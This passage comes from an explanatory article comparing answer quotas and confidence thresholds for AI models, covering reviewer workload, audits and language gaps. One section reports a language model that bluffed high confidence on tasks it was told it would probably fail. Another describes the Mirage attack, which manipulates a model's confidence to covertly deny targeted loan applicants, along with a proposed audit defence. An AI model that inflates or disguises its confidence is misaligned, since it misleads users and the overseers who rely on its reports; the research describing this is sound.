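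Neither approach transferred well to another dataset, NQ-Open. The trained model answered 10.0% of the questions, and 48.5% of its answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong. Both scored worse than a system that always abstained.

### Choosing a fixed share from a list

To fill a quota, a model has to compare questions with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested whether models could do this for a disaster manager with time to check 20% of the models' work. Four models labelled tweets from 16 disasters. In one task they decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, and in the other they identified the type of information it contained.

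The researchers chose tweets for checking in two ways. In one, the model gave its confidence in each label separately, and software picked the 20% with the lowest confidence. In the other, the model received a list of labelled tweets and picked the most likely mistakes itself, choosing 20 from 100, 10 from 50 or 5 from 25. The table gives average accuracy across the disasters. No real managers took part, so the figures assume that the manager corrects every mistake in the selected tweets.

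| Model and task | No checking | Random 20% | Software picks by confidence | Model picks 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, useful or not | 73.8% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, type of information | 90.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, useful or not | 73.0% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, type of information | 81.6% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o's own picks were better than the software's on one task and slightly worse on the other. Llama's picks were about as good as random ones. Asking for the whole selection at once was also quicker, taking Llama about 3 seconds for 100 tweets, compared with 18.4 seconds to rate them one by one.

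However, the models couldn't reliably keep to the quota. They sometimes returned too many or too few tweets, repeated some, or altered the codes that identified them. The researchers threw out these responses and took a majority vote over ten orderings of each list. The order affected the choice even when the response was valid. When GPT-4o chose 20 tweets out of 100 in the first task, the agreement between its picks from different orderings was between 0.26 and 0.69, where 1 means identical picks and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Software that sorts by confidence always selects exactly 20, and the order of the list matters only for ties.

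Shorter lists generally produced more valid responses, but using them meant applying the same quota to every list. If one group of 25 tweets contains ten mistakes and another contains none, checking five tweets from each group misses at least five mistakes.

### Why a single conversation can't keep a quota

Newer models probably count and copy more reliably than these did. But even a more capable deployed assistant usually sees only one conversation, while the quota applies to all of them.

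The earlier example had 80 easy questions, which the assistant gets right 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it gets right half the time. Suppose these 100 questions arrive in five conversations of 20, and one conversation contains all the hard ones. If the assistant keeps an 80% quota within each conversation, it answers 64 easy questions and 16 hard ones, with an expected error rate of 18%, the same as if it answered everything. With an 80% quota over all 100 questions, it would answer only the easy ones, with an expected error rate of 10%.

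If each conversation contains a single question, the assistant can't meet an 80% quota within one conversation. It could answer each question with 80% probability, which meets the quota on average but again leaves the error rate at 18%. It could also guess a suitable cutoff, but its coverage would then change with the mix of questions. To do better, it needs to know how confident it is about other users' questions or how many it has already answered. To apply a threshold, the assistant needs only the cutoff and its confidence in the current answer.

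Software can help a model meet a quota by counting its answers across conversations and adjusting the cutoff stated in each prompt. This can work even if the model doesn't follow the cutoff exactly, as long as it answers noticeably more questions when the cutoff falls. GPT-4o did this, so the software might be able to find a stated cutoff that gives 80% coverage. But GPT-4o doesn't apply a cutoff sharply, so it would still fill part of the quota with answers less confident than some it withheld. The software would have almost no control over the coverage of the trained Qwen3-14B, which moved by two percentage points when the cutoff moved by 20.

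## Which policy makes better use of human reviewers?

When human reviewers check the answers a model withholds, a quota keeps their workload predictable, while a threshold limits their work to answers worth checking. A developer can combine the two by using a threshold to decide which answers deserve review and capping the number of cases to fit the reviewers' time.

### How many reviewers each policy needs

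Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, each review takes three minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. Each reviewer can then check 120 answers a day.

| Share withheld | Cases a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 75 | 13 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 200 | 34 |

With an 85% quota, the developer needs 13 reviewers every day, as long as traffic stays at 10,000 questions. The number needed under a fixed cutoff can change overnight from one row of the table to another if the questions change.

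When the share of cases below the cutoff swings from day to day, the developer needs extra reviewers or has to delay some cases, even if the average stays the same. If the share alternates between 5% and 25%, it averages 15%, but the developer needs 21 reviewers to clear every case on the day it arrives. A team of 13 can keep up only if 940 of the 2,500 cases on each busy day wait until the next day.

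Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a review team as a queue in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80% of capacity and 25 at about 96%, the load that 1,500 cases would place on 13 reviewers. Because the 13 reviewers share one queue, the average wait would still be only about three minutes if cases arrived at random and every review took equally long. Once cases arrive faster than the team can clear them, waits grow without limit.

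The choice of model also affects staffing. At this volume, the 9.6-point gap in review rates between the two equally reliable systems mentioned earlier would mean 960 more cases a day, enough work for eight reviewers.

### When more cases arrive than people can check

Suppose the developer employs 13 reviewers and keeps 60 reviews a day for audits, which leaves 1,500 for withheld answers. As in the earlier 100-question example, the assistant correctly answers 90% of easy questions and half of hard ones, and its cutoff sends every hard question to a reviewer. For now, assume that reviewers correct every mistake they see.

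If hard questions rise from 15% to 40% of traffic, there are 4,000 cases for 1,500 review places. The developer can delay the other 2,500 cases, decline to answer them, or release the assistant's answers without review.

| Rule for the other 2,500 cases | Answers users receive that day | Wrong answers among them | Users without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 7,500 | 600 | 2,500, for now |
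| Decline | 7,500 | 600 | 2,500 |
| Answer unreviewed | 10,000 | 1,850 | 0 |

Delaying reviews works for a short surge, but after five such days the backlog is 12,500 cases, or 625 hours of work. The backlog will not shrink when the share returns to 15%, because new cases will fill all 1,500 places. Someone with an insurance claim may accept a delay, but a late review is little use in a live chat.

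Declining to answer keeps the wrong answers from users, but it also withholds 1,250 correct ones. Because half of all the withheld answers are wrong, releasing them unreviewed is better than declining only if a correct answer does more good than a wrong one does harm.

An 85% quota gives the same result as the last row of the table, because the assistant has to release 2,500 hard answers to meet it. Choosing a quota therefore means answering the overflow without review. With a cutoff, the developer still has to pick a rule for the overflow, and should do so before the first surge.

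### A ceiling and a test of worth

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show how to spend a limited number of reviews. If reviewers make no mistakes, the expected saving from reviewing an answer is

saving = chance the answer is wrong × harm of the error − cost of the review

If reviewers can take k cases, the best policy defers the k cases where review reduces total loss the most, leaving out any where review would increase it. This policy is best because deferring a case has the same effect on total loss regardless of which other cases the system defers.

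If a wrong answer in the ten-question example from the start wastes 30 minutes of users' time and a review takes three, reviewing the answer at confidence 0.30 saves 0.70 × 30 − 3 = 18 minutes on average. Reviewing the next five answers saves 13.5, 9, 6, 3 and 0.6 minutes, and reviewing any of the other four loses time. A team with time for three reviews should do the first three, but one with time for eight should do only six, because the seventh and eighth would together lose 2.1 minutes.

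The quota becomes a limit on the number of reviews, and the threshold is used to decide whether each review is worth its cost. Here the confidence cutoff is 0.9, because a review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 3/30. The developer can also see the value of adding staff, because each extra review place saves less than the one before it.

Whether a full check is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm an error does. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer can check all nine figures in a financial brief in 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every figure then saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

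Different kinds of error can also need different cutoffs. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With perfect reviewers, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above 1%, and a "warm" prediction if it is above 33.3%.

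#### Reviewers who make mistakes

When reviewers make mistakes, the expected harm of those mistakes counts against each review, along with the time it takes. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in the ten-question example, this adds the equivalent of three minutes to each review. The cutoff then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and only four answers are worth reviewing.

Yu and colleagues also prove that reviews raise accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases they receive. In the river study, the model was already right on about 93% of the days that the policy sent for review, because even a small risk of missing a warm day justified a check. With simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%. With reviewers who were right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. Reviewers can more easily improve on an assistant that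 withholds only its weakest answers, because it is right less often on those cases.

The study also shows why a policy that sends cases to review whenever review seems worthwhile needs a limit on how many it sends. When the researchers applied the model to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar data flagged every day's data at every station, so all the cases went to review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight stations, but only because the simulation assumed that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

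#### Live traffic

A live assistant can't rank a day's cases before they arrive, but it can adjust its cutoff to the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best policy defers an answer when its expected harm outweighs the review plus the extra delay the case will cause. With an empty queue, the cutoff in the example is 0.9. If the backlog is long enough that one more case adds nine minutes of delay, the total with the three-minute review is 12 minutes, and the cutoff falls to 1 − 12/30, or 0.6. In this model, the system has to release its own answer when the queue is full, although a developer could have it decline instead.

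The same reasoning can raise the cutoff on quiet days. If only 5% of questions are hard, the team receives 500 cases for its 1,500 places and is busy for 25 of its 75 hours. Reviewing 1,000 easy answers in the remaining time would find 100 more errors, which is a good use of that time if the reviewers would otherwise be idle. A strict quota would fill the places automatically, even when the reviewers had more useful work elsewhere.

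### Which errors a fixed budget catches

Gulati and Wunder tested three open models on two sets of mathematics problems, assuming reviewers could check 5% of the answers. They compared two ways to choose those answers, using either each model's own judgment of its answers or a probe. The table shows the share of all errors that fell within the reviewed 5%. The third column gives the largest share any score could catch, and the last gives the error rate among the unreviewed answers when the probe is used to choose which answers to review.

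| Model and problems | Answers wrong | Most a score could catch | Model's judgment | Probe | Error rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
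| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 46.7% |

The probe caught more errors in all six settings. On MATH, it caught close to the maximum possible for every model, so a better score could catch few additional errors. Llama's remaining error rate of 46.7% comes from its low accuracy and the small review budget, so the developer would need a better model or many more reviewers to reduce it.

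When reviewers could check 10% of answers, the probe's advantage was statistically clear in only four of the six settings. When the researchers trained the probe on one set of problems and used it on the other, with different generation settings, the model's own judgment ranked answers better than the probe in five of six tests. Developers who use a probe to choose which answers to review should therefore retest it whenever the questions or the model's settings change.

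#### Errors that reviewers can fix

Some errors are easier to correct than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked answers by their chance of being wrong, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and by how much harm it would do. They compared this with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and review capacity was 20%, or 144 answers.

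| Ranking | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of errors left after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

The lowest possible value in the first column is 0.600, because 144 reviews can reach at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers (1 − 144/360 = 0.600). Both rankings came close to this minimum, so almost every answer they sent to reviewers was wrong. However, ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that reviewers could correct with the available evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102.

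Whether this matters depends on what happens to an answer that reviewers can't fix. In the second column, such an error counts as still exposed. But if the assistant has withheld the answer, a reviewer who recognises the error can decline to release it. The two rankings are then almost equally good at keeping errors from users, and ranking by review value gives more users a correct answer.

Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, and the severity-weighted share of errors remaining rose from 0.549 to 0.668. At the 20% budget, the system sent 56 of 60 wrong numbers to review but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because the researchers had assumed those would be hard to repair. The errors were artificial, and the researchers used fixed rules to determine which ones counted as repaired, so the experiment doesn't show how well human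 reviewers would do.

### How accurate reviewers are

Automation bias can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

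A suggestion can still be worth showing if it is right often enough. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the same effects applied to withheld answers, half of which were wrong, showing reviewers the proposed answer would raise their accuracy by about four points on average. If wrong answers lowered accuracy as much as they did in the mammogram study, reviewers would do better to see only the question.

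#### Workload

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for ten.

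When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict made people less accurate at every time limit. Their accuracy fell by a relative 44.4% with two seconds and 31.1% with ten, but each condition had only two system errors and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, participants were right 78.9% of the time with the system's help, well below the system alone. By Yu and colleagues' break-even rule, sending all of these cases to such reviewers would have lowered accuracy. The participants were members of the public, and trained examiners might have done better.

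Extra work on each case can also discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct each figure they rejected missed more errors than those who only had to reject it. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

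#### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had participants search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Participants found the letter in these ordinary displays more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays known to contain it and gave feedback after each extra one. In a further experiment with two target letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Planted errors in a review queue would therefore need to resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

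*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that as a mock model became more accurate at marking targets in images, people became more likely to accept the marks it put in the wrong place.

Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied tests. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They fixed half of these faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the faulty task. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably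 went into the repair, but a developer who plans for three-minute reviews should check how many errors reviewers find in that time.

#### Steady and variable flows

Reviewers are less likely to be rushed under a quota than under a cutoff, but more likely to see long runs of correct answers. In the 10,000-question example, the model's answer is wrong in half of the cases below the cutoff, whatever the mix of questions. Under the 85% quota, the share of wrong answers among the cases reviewers see falls to 23% when only 5% of questions are hard, and to 10% when every question is easy. Reviewers are most likely to start approving answers without much thought on days like these.

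If a cutoff has no ceiling on the number of drafts sent for review, reviewers have to rush or fall behind during a surge. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that it is rational for congested reviewers to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute delays the rest of the queue. In one of their simulations, when risky drafts became more common, the risk at which a draft was worth checking rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful drafts through when those drafts were most common.

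Whether rushing is a mistake depends on the overflow rule. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of errors in three minutes and that, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume, each extra minute catches fewer errors than the last. On the day with 4,000 cases, the team could review 1,500 of them for three minutes each or all of them for just over one minute each.

| Use of 75 hours | Errors caught | Errors that reach users from the 4,000 cases |
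|---|---|---|
| Review all 4,000 quickly | 906 | 1,094 |
| Review 1,500 carefully, release the rest | 600 | 1,400 |
| Review 1,500 carefully, decline the rest | 600 | 150 |

Reviewing every case quickly catches more errors than reviewing only some carefully if the developer would release the rest unreviewed. If the developer is willing to have the assistant decline the rest instead, capping the number of cases sent to reviewers lets far fewer errors through. None of the experiments with human reviewers compared a quota with a threshold directly, so the size of these effects in a real review team is uncertain.

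### Auditing the answers that users receive

Reviewing withheld answers shows how often those answers are wrong, but not how often the released ones are. If reviewers find errors in half of the 1,500 withheld answers, the error rate among the 8,500 released answers could still be 5% or 30%.

Saketos and colleagues build this problem into their model, in which the system learns whether an answer was right only after sending it to an expert. Their algorithm initially treats the assistant as unreliable at every confidence level, and defers answers until it has evidence that they are safe to release. If it relied on early estimates instead, a few lucky answers could cause it to stop deferring, and it would never collect the evidence that those estimates were wrong. Even the cautious version assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Once it stops deferring answers at some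 level, it cannot detect a drop in accuracy there.

A random audit of the released answers, as suggested earlier, fills this gap. Each day, the software picks 60 of the released answers at random, regardless of confidence, and adds them to the review queue. Over five days that makes 300 audited answers and takes 15 hours. If 30 of them are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

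1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the error rate, but not a small improvement. To narrow the margin to one point, the team would have to check about 3,460 answers, which takes 173 hours.

Audits also find confident errors, which reviewers would miss if they saw only the cases with low confidence scores. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-benefit payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions could reach their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 could reach it by adding ordinary reviews of other cases.

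Review results can help a developer decide whether to change the queue. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, studied systems that detect cyberattacks, where reviewers usually check the least certain cases. Their method can replace up to a third of this queue with cases that look unusual for other reasons. Reviewers first check randomly chosen pairs, each with one proposed replacement and one case from the part of the queue that would be replaced. The queue changes only if the replacements contain enough additional errors. These checks used about 5% of the review budget on average, and the method corrected more errors than the usual queue in all four main tasks. The pairs can't replace a random audit, because the proposed cases aren't typical of everything the system released.

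An audit's accuracy depends on how well its reviewers spot errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to test whether overseers still catch them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, they will probably find only about 24 of the 30 real errors in the weekly audit. The developer can divide the measured rate of 8% by 0.8 to recover the true rate of 10%, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and reviewers rarely reject correct answers.

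## Who is denied answers, and can either policy be manipulated?

Under either policy, users whose questions get lower confidence scores receive fewer answers. An operator who controls the scores can therefore influence who is denied them.

### Equal coverage or equal error

Suppose an assistant receives 80 questions in English and 20 in Swahili. Its confidence scores are calibrated in both languages, but high scores are less common in Swahili.

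| Confidence | English questions | Swahili questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 56 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 12 |

A cutoff of 0.75 and an 80% quota over all the questions release the same 80 answers. The next table compares this result with the results of giving each language its own 80% quota or its own 10% error target.

| Rule | English coverage | English selective risk | Swahili coverage | Swahili selective risk | Expected errors |
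|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff or one quota | 90% | 8.3% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.0 |
| Separate quotas | 80% | 6.9% | 80% | 26.3% | 8.6 |
| Separate error targets | 95% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 8.2 |

With one rule for everyone, English speakers get answers to 90% of their questions and Swahili speakers to 40%. This gap isn't visible in the overall rate of 80% because most of the questions are in English. The assistant withholds a correct answer to 36% of all Swahili questions, compared with 6% of English ones.

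Separate quotas equalise coverage, but they require the assistant to give eight extra Swahili answers, each with a 40% chance of being wrong. These replace eight safer English answers, so errors rise although the total number of answers stays the same. The extra answers help Swahili speakers only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Separate error targets for each language equalise risk but widen the coverage gap from 50 to 65 percentage points. In this example, the assistant can equalise both risk and coverage only if it answers at most 20% of the questions in each language.

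When decisions are about people, groups can also differ in how often they get a favourable result. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) sets an abstention level for each group and requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the cases decided. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) lets a classifier abstain because a decision looks unfair. The system compares the decision with those made for similar people from a favoured group, and usually sends a confident but suspect decision to a reviewer with the reasons.

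### Gaps between languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial interfaces that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. Each interface received 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, with a probability cutoff of 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly recognised one request for the time in all three languages, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English version passed the cutoff.

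Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Among requests that an interface got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the cutoff 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. The error rate among handled requests never exceeded 8.2% in any language, so the main harm to speakers of other languages was lost service.

The researchers then fitted a separate cutoff for each language with a 5% error target. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average for the other languages. Translating every request into English first reduced the gap to between 6.7 and 13.7 points.

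Setting a separate error target for each language also requires labels in every language. With 300 labelled requests per language, or 15,300 in all, a certification procedure like those described earlier found a cutoff in 63% of trials on one interface and 55% on another, but in only 11% on gpt-6-luna.

A shared cutoff can also let through too many errors in one language. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained a simple text classifier to sort news in 16 African languages. A cutoff set on data from all the languages met its target on average, but only 79.5% of the labels it released for Somali articles were right. A cutoff set on Somali articles alone raised this to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

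An error target can leave a group with almost no answers if the model's confidence scores rank its correct and incorrect answers poorly. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. To keep their error rates in the African languages as low as in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. An ideal ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Recalibrating the scores separately for each language cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage did not improve because the order of the answers stayed the same.

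### How abstention can widen a gap in accuracy

Earlier work on image and text classifiers explains why abstaining more doesn't always help the group with the most errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It then misses patients with fluid who haven't been treated yet.

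We can see this effect by placing a group's answers on a line, with confident wrong answers on the left, uncertain answers in the middle and confident right answers on the right. Abstention removes answers from the middle. If most of the group's answers are on the left, the remaining answers can be wrong more often than before. Jones and colleagues prove that for a family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the cutoff increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and reduces it for a group that starts below 50%.

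When a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on the worst group fell as it answered fewer questions. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the questions raised accuracy in every group, but by different amounts. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

A quota and a threshold both remove the least confident answers, so both can have this effect. Training models to do better on whichever group had the highest loss reduced the effect, and abstention then improved accuracy in the worst-performing groups too. However, this training requires data that identifies each example's group.

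### A certified cutoff for each group

In July 2026, Salem and colleagues proposed a way to certify an error target for several groups of questions at once. They arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within each subject. The developer certifies a cutoff for each group, and the assistant tries the most specific one first. If the answer doesn't pass, the assistant tries the next broader group's cutoff, which the developer has calibrated on the questions left over from the narrower groups.

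The method divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups, so small groups are harder to certify. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group is allowed a 1% chance of failure. Certifying a group at a 10% error target then takes at least 44 released answers without a mistake, compared with 29 for a single cutoff.

The test of the method used 500 random splits of the ARC-Challenge questions. The table shows average coverage and, in brackets, the share of splits in which the error rate exceeded the 10% target.

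| Model | One certified cutoff | Group cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% (11.0%) | 47.8% (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% (9.0%) | 47.5% (0%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% (9.4%) | 8.4% (3.0%) |

Group cutoffs reduced coverage by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. In another test, hard questions rose from a third of the total to half. A single cutoff then exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate cutoffs for each difficulty level never exceeded it.

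Most of the improvement from the tree of cutoffs came from answering fewer questions. A single cutoff, with its coverage lowered to match, protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. The advantage of group cutoffs is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance how low coverage must go. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, however, Qwen and Gemma abstained on every question.

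The groups in these main tests were difficulty levels defined by the model's own confidence, so the results don't show how well the method would protect groups of users. The method also limits only errors, and Salem and colleagues acknowledge that a group with a high error rate will still receive fewer answers.

### Inflated confidence

An assistant has a reason to exaggerate its confidence if its operator earns money whenever people use it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that reports high or low confidence in a task and earns a fee if the user delegates the task, even if it then fails. They prove that always reporting honestly is not a stable strategy. If users trusted every report, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so exaggerating would not harm the agent's reputation.

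The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it each task's true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

The effect of score inflation depends on whether it changes the order of the answers. In the earlier square-root example, every score rose but the order stayed the same, so a batch quota selected the same answers while a fixed cutoff released more. A live quota also releases more until the developer resets its cutoff.

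Likewise, correcting inflated scores without reordering them helps a developer with a fixed cutoff but makes no difference to a batch quota. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that correcting overconfidence with a single scaling factor reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the risk-coverage curve.

Inflation can also remove information by giving good and bad answers the same score. In the confidence game, a bluff makes a doubtful task look like a safe one. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the language model's bluffing destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss is unrecoverable even for a user who knows how the agent bluffs.

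Inflating only some scores can defeat both policies. Suppose the operator in the ten-question example raises the scores of the two weakest answers from 0.45 and 0.30 to 0.99. The 80% quota and the 0.75 cutoff then release the same eight answers, with an expected error rate of 21.9%. Before the change, the rate was 15.0% under the quota and 8.3% under the cutoff. Under the quota, reviewers now receive the answers at 0.70 and 0.60 instead of the two weakest, so the number of errors they can expect to find falls from 1.25 to 0.70.

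Either policy can favour wrong answers without any deliberate manipulation. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance. A developer with labelled answers could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72 on the same questions. Without labels, either policy would favour the fabrications.

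### Refusals disguised as uncertainty

An operator can also lower confidence scores to deny people a service. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence in their cases, then puts the applicants through a long review or asks them for extra documents. The applicants may give up, and regulators see fewer rejections.

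The researchers built an attack of this kind, called Mirage. It trains the model to keep the right outcome on top for the targeted people, but with a probability close to that of the alternatives. With C possible outcomes, the target probability for the right one is

ε + (1 − ε) / C

In the loan experiment, C was 2 and ε was 0.2, so the attack aimed for a confidence of 60%. It targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

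The targeted group made up 2.2% of the cases. Under an 80% quota, the lender could withhold answers in all of these cases as part of the 20% it normally withholds, leaving overall coverage unchanged. Under a fixed cutoff, coverage would fall by at most 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

The proposed remedy, Confidential Guardian, checks calibration. An auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the lender commits to one model. The lender then proves that the scores came from that model and that confidence is close to accuracy in every confidence band. This is done with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal the information behind the statement being proved. In the loan experiment, the attack produced a gap of 11.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in the targeted band.

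Checking 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model at the measured speed, and about 93 hours for a model that estimates age from photographs. Large language models are far bigger than both, so the method would need to become much more efficient before auditors could routinely use it on them.

The auditor's sample also has to include enough of the targeted people, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed them. A failed check doesn't prove misconduct, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. Unfair treatment can also go undetected. If a lender never collected good data about a group, its model could be genuinely uncertain about the group's members and pass the check, while the lender still denied most of them a decision.

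### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check coverage from a log but needs labels to check an error rate. The table also shows what an outsider needs to check claims about groups and withheld answers.

| Operator's claim | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant answers 80% of questions | A log of which questions it answered |
| It answers 80% of questions from each group | The log and the group for each question |
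| It uses the same cutoff for everyone | The log, the scores and proof of where the scores came from |
| At most 10% of answers to each group are wrong | Labels for a sample of released answers from each group |
| It withholds answers only when they are doubtful | Labels and scores for a sample of withheld answers |

Detecting a coverage gap can also take less data than detecting a gap in error rates. In the English and Swahili example, one rule for everyone gave a coverage gap of 50 percentage points, which a random sample of 100 log entries from each language would measure to within about 11 points. The gap in error rates was only 4.2 points, and an outsider would need about 410 labelled answers from each language to reduce the margin of error to 4.2 points.

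A log is useful only if it is complete and based on a sensible definition of an answer. An operator could meet a quota by counting vague replies as answers, or by adding easy questions to the traffic. Outsiders can measure both coverage and errors without the log by sending questions with known answers, as Yao and colleagues did. However, an operator might recognise questions from a public dataset and treat them differently.

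Outsiders should also measure coverage separately from calibration. On gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues detected no difference in calibration error between English and any other language, even though coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. They recommend that evaluations report coverage for each language at the cutoff in use.
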